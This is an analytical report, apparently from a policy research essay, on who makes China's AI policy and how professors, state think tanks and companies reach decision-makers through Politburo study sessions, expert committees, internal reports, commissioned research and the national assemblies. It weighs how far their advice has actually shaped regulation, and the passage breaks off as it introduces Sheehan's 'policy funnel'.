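# How professors and companies shape China's AI policy, and how far their views help to forecast Beijing's responses

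## Who decides AI policy in China, and who advises them?

China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of development plans, binding rules for companies, technical standards and diplomacy. The Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (together, the party-state) make that policy, mostly in closed meetings. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. From 2021 regulators issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. In August 2025 the State Council added "AI+", a programme to spread AI through industry, consumption, public services and government.

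University scientists, law professors, researchers at state institutes and company executives advised officials on parts of this work, and many of them also write and speak in public. Foreign analysts cannot attend the meetings, so they study the advisers' public statements. How useful those statements are depends on who makes the decisions and how close the advisers are to the decision-makers.

### The Party above the ministries

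The Politburo, a group of 24 senior Party leaders, and its smaller Standing Committee are at the top of China's political system. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, leads both. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, runs the ministries, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws. But the Party holds the real power, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide Matt Sheehan wrote after the US–China summit of May 2026. Party bodies direct state bodies through reporting lines and through Party committees inside the state bodies.

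The central commissions sit between the Politburo and the ministries. They are Party bodies, led by members of the top leadership, and each sets direction for several ministries in one field. The Politburo reviewed rules for them on 30 June 2025. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), it told them to concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks, and to avoid "taking over others' functions". The warning suggests that the leadership saw a risk of the commissions overstepping. The South China Morning Post's *New rules to set boundaries for China's top decision-making bodies* (2025) described their responsibilities as "often nebulous". NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows the National People's Congress, pointed out that the Party can also create such bodies above State Council agencies without a vote of the legislature.

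Two commissions matter most for AI. The Party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 as part of a wider reorganisation (*Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, 2023, published in English by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The commission sets national research priorities and coordinates military and civilian technology. According to the State Council, State Councilor Xiao Jie told lawmakers that the commission was needed because of international competition and "external containment and suppression". Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, chairs it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) serves as its office. The central commission also has its own advisers. A National Science and Technology Advisory Commission reports to it, and an ethics commission works under it as an expert committee.

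The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the internet, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is its office. It is unclear from public documents who chairs the commission. In November 2023 the China scholar Rogier Creemers still named Xi as chairman in an interview with Mercy Kuo (2023), *In a League of Its Own*. In March 2024 unnamed sources said in the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say* that Cai Qi had taken over in the first half of 2023, though Beijing had not announced it. Sheehan's 2026 map lists Cai as chairman.

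Scholars disagree somewhat about how closely top leaders involve themselves in the details of AI policy. Sheehan finds that ministries, the CAC and the economic planning agency issued almost all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them supplied political direction and approval. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) go further in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*. They call the State Council's strategic plans "wish lists", which ministries have wide discretion in turning into policy, and judge that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the specifics. That second judgment deserves some caution, since outsiders would not see an unpublished instruction. On either account, an adviser who has never met a Politburo member could still shape a rule by working with the officials who draft it.

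### What each body does on AI

| Body | Main work on AI | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes and enforces binding rules; requires companies to register and test models | Published regulations |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; runs AI+; reportedly coordinates AI policy across ministries | State Council document for AI+; private accounts for the wider role |
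| MOST | Advises on science strategy; funds major research projects | Published reform plan; Sheehan's analysis |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial use; develops standards; co-signs CAC rules | Published documents and press conferences |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy, through its Department of Arms Control | The department head's title, "coordinator for AI affairs"; Sheehan's analysis |
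| Ministry of State Security | Takes part in tests related to cyber vulnerabilities; comments publicly on AI and national security | Sheehan's account for the tests; published texts for the comments |

The CAC has the most influence over regulation. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), it opened a security review of the ride-hailing company DiDi in July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in New York, and suspended new user registrations. For years its main concern with AI was "content security", which meant keeping algorithms and chatbots from disrupting China's existing controls on online content. Over roughly the past two years, according to Sheehan, it has also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyber attacks and the risks of AI agents. Two organisations under it, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity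 coordinator CNCERT, do much of the technical work.

The NDRC's role is the hardest to document. Sheehan reports that China's leaders grew alarmed at the gap with the United States after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments, but Beijing never made the role formal or public. He has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group but cannot confirm it. The public evidence is consistent with this account. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key regulations. The State Council told it to "strengthen overall coordination" in the AI+ programme, according to CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), though that instruction covers only AI+. In July 2026 the NDRC released an international plan that includes work on rules, ethics and safety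 (Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026)). China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that NDRC officials presented the next phase of AI+ that November. A broad coordinating role therefore looks likely, but how it works and whether other ministries comply remain unknown.

MOST has lost influence over AI regulation. Richard Uber, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US National Intelligence University monograph with information to December 2020, named MOST and MIIT as the two lead ministries. MOST had probably written the 2017 plan, and it led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT was in charge by the time those reviews became a final regulation in 2025. People in China told Sheehan that MOST is now meant to resemble the White House science office. MIIT has kept a large practical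 role. Its vice minister Xin Guobin said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were organising ethics reviews (Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026)).

Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the CAC as favouring stricter control than MOST and MIIT do. In April 2025 they expected the pressure for growth to raise the standing of the two ministries. In a map a year later, Sheehan instead placed the CAC and the NDRC slightly above their peers and described MOST's role in domestic regulation as largely indirect. An adviser's influence presumably depends on the standing of the body that listens to them.

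The Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of State Security are less prominent in domestic rule-making. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, which also included MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT, in the 2024 AI talks with the United States. The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, has also commented publicly on AI. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, noted remarks on AI by its minister, and *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, by the translator David Cowhig (2026), listed a newer text from the ministry on AI and national security.

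### The advisers

University scientists advise on what the technology can do and how it may develop. Law and policy professors work on the form of rules. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law produced separate drafts of a national AI law. Academicians, the elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, hold the country's highest scientific title. State think tanks are research institutes under a ministry or Party body. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under MIIT, appears most often in AI policy. Company executives and engineers contribute knowledge of their own products. Qiao-Franco and van Beek found people from SenseTime, Tencent, Xiaomi and iFlytek on the national committee for information security standards.

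One person may belong to several of these groups and also to the state. The Wire China, a business magazine, profiled 52 leading figures in Chinese AI in early 2025. Gao Wen was at once a Peking University professor, the director of the government-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory and a Party member. In 2018 he had lectured on AI at a Politburo study session, where a specialist briefs the top leaders. Tang Jie held a chair at Tsinghua University, had co-founded the company Zhipu AI and was an academic vice director at the state-run Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Wu Zhaohui, whom Sheehan describes as a former AI scientist, was vice minister of science and technology before becoming a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

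Academics who advise on AI policy in China are not necessarily independent of the state, which funds the laboratories, runs the leading universities and chooses who sits on its committees. A scientist who directs a state laboratory may depend on the ministry he advises for next year's funding. That does not make him a government spokesman, because MOST, MIIT and the CAC disagree among themselves, and he may agree with any of them or none.

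### Access, influence and the four points where advice can matter

Advisers can have access to decision-makers without influencing what they decide. Gao's lecture is firm evidence of access, but by itself it is no evidence that any Politburo member changed his mind. The draft AI laws are a similar case. The State Council put an AI law in its legislative work plans for 2023 and 2024, and the scholars had texts ready, but more pressing economic problems then delayed the law. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the impact of the Academy of Social Sciences draft "difficult to predict", because earlier expert drafts in similar fields had very different outcomes.

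Advice can matter when officials decide that a problem exists, choose an approach, draft the text or carry out the policy. An adviser may succeed at one stage and fail at the next.

To show that an adviser put a problem on the agenda, a researcher would want a dated warning and a later official act that refers to it, such as a leader's written instruction on the adviser's report. Timing alone is not enough evidence. For example, the leadership rethought its AI policy after ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's success is enough to explain that change without an adviser's warning.

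The choice of approach is harder to observe, because the rejected options seldom become public. The best evidence would be an official who changed position after hearing the case for another. Sheehan provides a partial example. In 2024 Chinese specialists urged the government to form an AI safety institute, and after months of debate it instead created CnAISDA, an association of existing organisations. The specialists seem to have helped put the question on the government's agenda, but they did not get the body they asked for. Foreign experts had also told Beijing that it would need an institute to be considered for an international network, and this may be why the government took up the question.

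Drafting leaves more written records. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined generative AI standards due to take effect in November 2025. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a voluntary safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to those standards, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety. This shows that they had access to the drafting process, but showing influence would take more specific evidence, such as a clause that changed between two drafts in the way a contributor had requested, preferably one that departed from the regulator's first wording.

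Implementation offers another chance to influence a rule, because someone must decide what it requires in practice. The same standards require a developer to keep at least 2,000 test questions for its model and update them at least monthly. An organisation that played a key part in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, which spelled out point by point what counts as a violation. Whoever writes such questions decides much of what the rule means. Evidence of influence at this stage would come from the tests regulators adopt, the models they approve, and the exemptions a company sought and got.

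Resemblance between advice and policy is weaker evidence of influence than any of this. Advisers and officials may have drawn on the same sources. The Academy of Social Sciences draft borrowed from existing Chinese rules, court rulings and the European Union's AI Act, all of which a ministry's lawyers can read for themselves. The ideas may also have come from the ministry. Ministries commission research from universities and use scholars to present policy. Trivium China reported that on 9 May 2026 the NDRC published commentaries by state-affiliated academics on how to develop "future industries". A reader who found such essays a year later could easily mistake them for the source of the policy. Ministries may also favour advisers who already agree with them. And when many scholars publish, almost any policy will match something one of them proposed. A match counts for more when the proposal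 was early and specific, the ministry concerned had opposed it, and no foreign law already contained it.

### The word *anquan*

Translation makes it harder still to compare advice with policy. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In a note to the AI+ document, CSET's translators define safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm, and choose between the two words case by case. Official usage is broader than either definition. Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that when Xi speaks of *anquan* in technology, he means national security as well as the proper working of a system.

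The choice of English word can therefore change what a document appears to be about. The Chinese original of one standard has the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but CSET's translation of the text uses "safety" in most places. DigiChina's translation (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper is titled "AI Security White Paper", but the paper's discussion of *anquan* begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the public worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

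The word also covers political control. The generative AI standards that the China Media Project examined list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A draft standard on training data (CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*) combines physical safety and the prevention of disinformation with the censorship of criticism of Party rule. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw in the companies' 2024 pledge a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. The China Media Project disputed this reading on such grounds, describing the pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first.

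The standards support the China Media Project on what regulators enforced at the time, but they do not show that *anquan* means only censorship. Later in 2025, TC260 and CNCERT published a second version of their AI safety framework, and Sheehan finds that it focuses significantly on extreme risks such as loss of human control over AI. Organisations under the same regulator thus use one word for the risk that a chatbot criticises the Party and the risk that nobody can stop an AI system. A reader has to look at the risks listed beside the word to know which danger a Chinese author means.

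## By what channels does expert advice reach the leadership?

Experts reach China's leaders by lecturing to them, sitting on committees, writing confidential reports, doing research commissioned by the state, working in ministries' own institutes and holding seats in two national assemblies. State media cover the lectures within a day or so, but the reports stay secret unless someone involved talks about them. Outsiders therefore know more about the lectures, which may not be the channel that changes the most decisions.

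### How officials prepare a Politburo study session

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began regular Politburo study sessions in December 2002, and Xi kept them. Hart (2021), in *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities*, counted 151 by June 2021, about eight a year. Two Party offices do most of the organising. The Central Policy Research Office, the leadership's own policy staff, manages the topics and lecture content, and the General Office of the Central Committee handles arrangements and approvals. Politburo members can suggest topics from their own portfolios, and the central commissions and other policy bodies can also make suggestions. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, presumes that the general secretary makes the final choice.

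*The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) reconstructs the next steps from Chinese press accounts. The ministry responsible for the subject assembles a research team and picks a lecturer, whom the General Office must approve. Sometimes several teams write competing texts. A team usually has three months, after which the two Party offices check the final version. Officials then attend two or three full rehearsals and correct even the lecturer's volume, tone and speed.

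In *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*, a China Daily article (Wu, Jiang and Li 2011), three people who had lectured to Hu Jintao's Politburo described how much freedom they had had. Zhang Baijia, a Party historian, went through three or four drafts and said the final one "does not reflect the speaker's personal opinion to a large extent". Jia Kang, an economist at a Finance Ministry institute, could not go beyond the approved notes. Zhou Dadi, an energy specialist, could give his own opinion but also had to present the opposing ones and tell the leaders which view was mainstream. Zhang thought that scientists and economists had more freedom than people who lectured on politics, although Jia, an economist, described having little. Practice may have changed since Hu's time.

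A session lasts about two hours. Under Hu, two experts usually shared the lecture, half an hour of questions followed, and the general secretary closed with ten minutes of remarks. Xi usually invites one lecturer and speaks for longer than Hu did. Gore estimates from published texts that two of Xi's speeches took about 30 and 45 minutes.

Xi also brings in more officials and executives. Gore counts 35 lecturers in Xi's first term who were not scholars, and none in Hu's. But Lu's list of Hu's lecturers includes officials from the banking regulator and the Party's internet bureau, so the contrast is less sharp than Gore's count suggests. Only 29 of the 87 people on Lu's list came from universities, and more than half came from institutes of the government, the army or the Party. On new technologies, however, Xi's Politburo has repeatedly turned to university scientists, who have lectured on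 AI, blockchain (in 2019) and quantum technology (in 2020).

### The AI sessions of October 2018 and April 2025

The Politburo held its first session on AI on 31 October 2018. The South China Morning Post reported that it followed a Politburo meeting on the economic damage the leaders expected from the trade war with the United States. Gao Wen spoke on the current state of AI and its trends. According to the readout, translated by DigiChina, Xi wanted China to be in the front rank of AI theory and to hold the "critical and core" technologies firmly in its own hands. He encouraged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier. He listed many applications, from schools, hospitals and care for the elderly to public security. In a few sentences on risk near the end, he told officials to analyse and prevent potential dangers, support research on legal and ethical questions, and keep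 AI "secure, reliable, and controllable".

The second session was held on 25 April 2025, and this time the official subject was the development *and supervision* of AI. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its former president. He founded a national competition for self-driving vehicles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

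Xi had become more specific about self-reliance. According to CSET's translation of the readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and foundational software, and for a complete AI system of hardware and software under China's own control. He also admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's English version omits this admission, but CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025) includes it in both Chinese and English. The newsletter Sinocism called the passage on chips bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei.

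The later readout put applications in its title, while the earlier one mentioned them only in the body. Xi now wanted companies to lead an innovation system that also included universities, research institutes and users. He said the state should use tools such as taxes, government procurement and intellectual property protection. An anonymous author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, took the new emphasis to mean spreading existing technology more than inventing new kinds. Neither readout mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most mental tasks.

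In a paragraph devoted to risk, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and he asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Specialists commenting in DigiChina's *Forum* disagreed about how much had changed. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by the continuity, given how far the technology had advanced since 2018. Scott Singer thought the speech was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI judged that it amplified existing policy without changing its direction.

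Wagner and Zhou's argument is the stronger one. The call for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" uses the same Chinese words as in 2018. Wagner and Zhou also found that China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines and a national emergency plan revised two months before the session already contained mechanisms similar to the new warning systems. The difference was that the general secretary himself now asked for such systems, in stronger language.

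The last paragraph, on international cooperation, had no counterpart in 2018. In it, Xi called AI a potential "international public good" and promised to help developing countries. Singer believed Xi had borrowed the phrase from international scientists, who had described AI safety as a global public good at a meeting in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk also found some influence plausible, since the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan had joined in that statement and had himself lectured to the Politburo. But it pointed out that Xi was speaking of AI's benefits, while the scientists meant protection from its dangers. It also noted that the Chinese text has the word for "international", which Xinhua's English report translated as "global", so the case for borrowing is weaker in Chinese than it appears in English.

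Neither lecture is public. Xinhua described each in one sentence, reporting that the professor explained the subject and made suggestions. *它山之石资料汇编* (2025), a digest from Zheng's own Xi'an Jiaotong University, reproduced Xinhua's sentence when it covered his session four days later. Outsiders do not know what Gao or Zheng recommended, what the leaders asked, or which suggestions they accepted. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that the 2025 session dealt with the most extreme risks, but could not confirm it.

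The lecturers' other writings cannot establish what they said in their lectures. Both men have spoken about the dangers of AI, and the ChinaTalk author took this as a hopeful sign about the experts Xi chooses. But Gao's co-written paper on the risks of AGI appeared in 2021, three years after his lecture. Zheng has warned that AI is a double-edged sword, but a team wrote his lecture and two Party offices approved it, so it may not have reflected his own views. Xi's full speech may be published one day, as his speech to a November 2015 session was in August 2020, but the lecture would still be missing.

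### Do the lectures inform the leaders or support a settled policy?

Some lecturers remember discussions with the leaders. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations, recalled that Hu asked him about financial security after his 2004 lecture and later discussed it with him alone. Zhang Baijia found that some leaders disagreed with him about whether economic reform had become harder. Zhang Li, who ran a research centre under the Ministry of Education, believed that his August 2006 lecture had changed policy, because the government then raised subsidies for poor rural students and waived tuition at some teacher-training universities. The ministry may have been preparing those measures anyway. Jia Kang told China Daily that a single lecture does not directly shape policy, and described its influence as "subtle and imperceptible".

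Experts who lecture to the leadership can also gain influence later. Wan Gang, a university president, spoke to the Politburo about science strategy in December 2004 and was minister of science and technology by 2007. Lu, who reports the case, doubts that one lecture explains such promotions, but thinks the sessions let leaders judge an expert's ability.

But the order of events suggests that both AI lectures supported policies already in place. The State Council had published its national AI plan more than a year before Gao spoke. By the time Zheng spoke, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024 had called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, and the government's work report of March 2025 had promised to continue the AI+ programme. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised the world in December 2024 and January 2025, may explain the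 timing of Zheng's lecture. ChinaTalk noted that three months of preparation starting in January would end in April. However, the lecturers cited by China Daily spoke of three to six months, and six months of preparation would have begun before DeepSeek's success.

According to Lu, staff of the General Office similarly told Chinese reporters that the sessions did far more to help carry out decisions than to improve them. Gore believes that under Xi they have increasingly become a venue for "policy signalling". China Daily (2020) also wrote that their function goes "far beyond informing policymaking". That sentence matches one in Lu's 2007 paper almost word for word, so it is not independent support, but it is notable that a state newspaper was willing to print it.

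Events after the sessions fit the same reading. The Center for Strategic Translation, which publishes a glossary of Party terms, explains that the topics signal priorities to officials across the country. In May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology's study guide for staff and students, *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), made Xi's remarks on AI compulsory reading. It listed as optional an article on how to understand Xi's statements about AI by Gao Wen, who had once briefed the Politburo. Hart found that when MIIT and the CAC issued guidance on blockchain in 2021, they referred to Xi's speech at the 2019 blockchain session. The NDRC likewise published the academics' essays on "future industries" in May 2026, more than three months after Xi chaired a Politburo session on that subject on 30 January (readout in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, 2026).

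The sessions probably do little to set the direction of AI policy, but they may affect details. The months of preparation may matter more than the lecture, because the expert's team then exchanges drafts with the offices that serve the general secretary. An unfamiliar idea, such as an early-warning system for AI, could pass from the team's draft into Xi's remarks, though this is a guess because nobody outside has seen the drafts. Experts can also use the readout afterwards. Lu observed that groups outside the government cite the sessions as proof that the leadership supports their cause, and a Chinese safety researcher can now quote Xi on "unprecedented" risks.

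The State Council, like the Politburo, holds study sessions on AI. Premier Li Qiang chaired one on 11 February 2026 and called for a "comprehensive push" in innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). State Council sessions are closer than the Politburo's to the officials who have to carry out the policy.

### Expert committees

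A ministry or commission appoints an expert committee, usually from people it already knows. Members comment on plans, review projects and sometimes write guidelines. Their advice goes first to the body that appointed them, and a top leader may never see it. The public may learn the members' names and read an occasional document, but seldom sees the minutes.

The government formed the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee in 2018 to help carry out the 2017 AI plan, so the committee itself had no part in setting the plan's goals, although individual members may have advised on them earlier. It could affect which projects received money and how ministries understood their tasks. A committee seat also seems to bring scientists to officials' notice. Gao Wen sat on the committee in the same year that he lectured to the Politburo, and Zheng had been a member of the first national expert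 committee on "informatization", the official term for spreading digital technology through government and the economy. Huang Renwei, a scholar at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that ministries sometimes pick Politburo lecturers from their own pools of experts.

Companies also have some access. Min Wanli, a former chief machine intelligence scientist at Alibaba's cloud business, served on a committee that advised MOST on AI strategy, according to The Wire China. Other company staff help write technical standards, and a few executives meet top leaders in person.

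An expert committee on AI governance under MOST may have influenced Xi's 2025 request for monitoring and warning systems. Wagner and Zhou found an earlier version of these systems in the AI ethics guidelines that the committee issued in 2021, and the committee may have kept the idea under discussion until the leadership adopted it. But the national emergency plan, which the government had revised shortly before Xi's request, contained similar mechanisms for disasters of all kinds, and Xi's staff could have taken the wording from there.

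### Internal references and academicians' letters

Internal references (*neican*) are restricted reports that carry news or advice to officials. Journalists at state news agencies write some, and researchers at universities and institutes write others. Editors and leaders' staff decide which reports to pass upwards, and a leader who finds one useful may write a comment or an instruction on it. This channel gives experts their best chance to put a new argument before a senior leader in their own words. It is also the hardest channel to study, because the reports are secret and the leaders' comments usually are too.

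The little information that becomes public about expert reports is a biased sample. A university has good reason to publicize that a vice premier read its professor's report, but no reason to disclose that a report went unread. Outsiders therefore hear of some successes and hardly any failures, so they cannot calculate how often a report has an effect.

Academicians can also write to leaders directly. In the classic example, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, in March 1986 to urge him to start a national programme in advanced technology. Deng approved the idea within days, which led to the 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter. The evidence of influence is about as strong as it gets, because the proposal is dated, Deng approved it in writing, and the programme followed from both. Zheng Nanning later became a chief scientist in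 the programme's information technology field.

Nothing similar is public for Xi's decisions on AI. Xi wrote a letter of high praise to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua who takes part in international talks on AI safety. ChinaTalk saw this as a good sign for AI safety. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but not that he has accepted Yao's advice on AI.

Private conversations leave even less of a record. Lu noted that senior officials can call in an expert for a one-to-one talk at any time. For a leader who really wants to know something, this may be more useful than a rehearsed lecture to the whole Politburo.

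### Commissioned research and the chokepoint consortium

Ministries and state funding agencies also pay for research on questions that officials want answered. They announce the questions, scholars apply, and the winners write reports for officials and articles for journals. This channel is easier to follow than internal references because the announcements and articles are usually public, even when the reports are not.

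*Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha 2023) traces one such project. Chinese officials use the word "chokepoint" for a technology that China must import and a foreign government could cut off. The danger became urgent after Huawei's finance chief was arrested in Vancouver in December 2018. On 24 April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's main funder of basic research, invited proposals on how to achieve breakthroughs in chokepoint technologies. The money came from a programme meant to give high-level decision-makers timely analysis and advice on urgent policy questions. Less than a month after the call, the US Commerce Department placed Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

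The same department of the foundation had also moved quickly in June 2017, when it asked for studies on the US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement about three weeks after President Trump announced the withdrawal.

Six lead scholars won the chokepoint grants and managed dozens of researchers for a year. The budget was small, with 250,000 yuan (about US$35,000) for the general project and 160,000 yuan for the more specific topics. Chen Jin, a professor of innovation studies at Tsinghua, led the general project. Zhang Zhihe of Shaanxi Normal University studied semiconductors and worked closely with two chip manufacturers and an industry association in Hubei province, which gave companies a way to contribute to a study that professors wrote. Zhang's recommendations included more money for talent, closer cooperation between universities and companies, and stronger support for basic science.

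A summary on a Shaanxi Normal University website claims that eight senior officials appraised the project's reports, three of them at the level of a provincial vice-governor. It also says that a confidential report went to Liu He, the vice premier responsible for the economy. In a 2020 paper, Chen and a co-author found coordination between government departments inadequate and called for a "higher-level" national system for science and technology decisions. In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which closely resembles their proposal. Laha wrote that their thinking "foreshadowed" the commission.

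The evidence does not show that the professors brought about the commission. The report for Liu came from Zhang's project, but the proposal for a higher-level body appeared in Chen's paper. No public document shows that Liu read Chen's proposal or that Zhang's report repeated it. The account of the report for Liu also comes from the university that produced it.

The idea was not new to the leadership either. Liu already belonged to a leading group for science and technology, an earlier high-level body with a similar purpose. A government worried about technology and dissatisfied with one coordinating body could set up a stronger one without a professor's help. American pressure continued during the three years between the paper and the reform, and the government gave foreign pressure as a reason for the new commission. Chen and the officials who designed the commission may have been responding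 to the same events.

Laha thinks officials were probably considering many of the consortium's ideas already, and that the research added support for those ideas. Two of his examples fit this view. The Ministry of Education announced new research platforms in February 2019, two months before the foundation invited proposals. The reform of engineering research centres, which matched Zhang's advice, was under way before his paper came out.

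The consortium is therefore good evidence of access, though some of that evidence is self-reported, but weak evidence of influence. The state had also chosen the question, and officials had decided that chokepoints were a problem before the scholars started, so the research could only help them choose a solution or defend one.

### State think tanks

Researchers at state think tanks advise the government as part of their job, and the ministries that employ them can request a paper at any time. Lu's count of Politburo lecturers from 2002 to 2007 gives an idea of their standing. Of the 87 lecturers, 14 came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, six from the State Council's Development Research Center and four from the NDRC's research academy. Peking University and Tsinghua, the country's two most famous universities, supplied seven between them. Ministries often provided the lecturers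 on their own subjects. When the Politburo studied the internet in January 2007, one of the two speakers was Cao Shumin, from the telecommunications academy that later became CAICT.

This closeness makes the influence of think tanks likely but very hard to measure. Zhou Dadi, a researcher at the NDRC's academy, lectured to the Politburo on energy in June 2005. The five-year plan that began in 2006 included a binding target to improve energy efficiency by 20 percent, and Zhou later said that his lecture had laid "a very solid foundation" for the new energy policies. But the NDRC also drafts the five-year plans. Zhou may have convinced the Politburo, or the NDRC may have used his lecture to prepare the leaders for a target it already wanted. Hu had told the session that its aim was to find common ground, which didn't necessarily mean changing policy.

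It is also hard to tell whether CAICT's papers influence the standards adopted by MIIT, its parent ministry. Think tanks publish white papers and articles, but the memos that would show their influence stay inside the ministry. A think tank's paper is probably a better guide to what its parent ministry is considering than to what an independent expert believes.

### The advisory and legislative assemblies

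The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is an advisory body that cannot make laws. Its members include scientists, executives, religious figures and celebrities, and the Party has a decisive say in who joins. Deputies to the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, win their seats through indirect elections that the Party controls. Both assemblies meet every March. Members of either can submit written proposals, which go to the responsible ministry for a reply.

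People who work in AI hold some of the seats in these assemblies. The Wire China lists Qiao Yu, lead scientist at the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, as a CPPCC member, and Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the AI company Baichuan, as a former member of one of the assemblies. Members publicise their proposals freely, so this channel is the easiest to observe, but it is also easy to overrate. AI was a favourite subject at the March 2025 meetings, so some proposals are likely to match later policy by chance. A ministry's reply shows that an official dealt with the proposal, but it is evidence of influence only if it announces a change that the ministry had not already planned.

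The NPC's Standing Committee, which does most of the legislative work between the yearly meetings, also listens to lectures, some of them public. In 2018 it heard one on AI from Tan Tieniu, a pattern recognition specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The text of his lecture, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, is probably the closest outsiders can get to what Gao told the Politburo that year. Tan began by crediting Xi with pointing out the direction for AI. Such a lecture can still contain unwelcome facts, but the scientist presents them as help with a policy the leader has already chosen.

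### The channels compared

| Channel | Access to decision-makers | What becomes public | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study sessions | Direct, to the whole Politburo, with a text that Party offices have approved | Topic, lecturer and a summary of Xi's speech; the lecture stays secret | Strong that sessions spread policy; weak that lectures change it |
| Expert committees | Regular, mainly to the ministry that appoints them | Some names and guidelines, few minutes | Possible effect on details and wording; little sign of effect on goals |
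| Internal references and academicians' letters | Can reach a top leader if staff pass them on | Almost nothing, apart from successes that authors report | Strong for the 863 Program in 1986; no public test for AI |
| Commissioned research | Reports can reach a vice premier, on questions the state has chosen | Calls for proposals and journal articles; rarely the reports | Good for access in the chokepoint case; unproven for influence |
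| State think tanks | Constant, through the parent ministry | White papers and articles; rarely internal memos | Influence likely, but hard to separate from the ministry's own plans |
| CPPCC and NPC | Proposals go to ministries; lectures reach the NPC Standing Committee | Many proposals and some lectures | Weak, because many proposals will match policy by chance |

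## How much of China's AI regulation can be traced to academics?

Most expert advice reaches Chinese officials in private, but the rules they issue are public, and an analyst can try to trace the text back to its sources. Matt Sheehan did this for China's first AI regulations in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment. He found that academics helped the CAC with the drafting, and a few clauses probably came from their work. But the first of these regulations began with the Party's worries about online content, and the borrowed term with the best-documented origin came from a company, not a university. Legal scholars have had the least success with their largest project, a national AI law. They published a first draft in 2023, and in November 2026 China still had no such law.

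### The policy funnel

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers. He calls the top layer real-world roots. A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit what the government can do about it. ChatGPT created such a problem, and China's hopes for growth and a leading place in AI limited how strictly regulators could respond.

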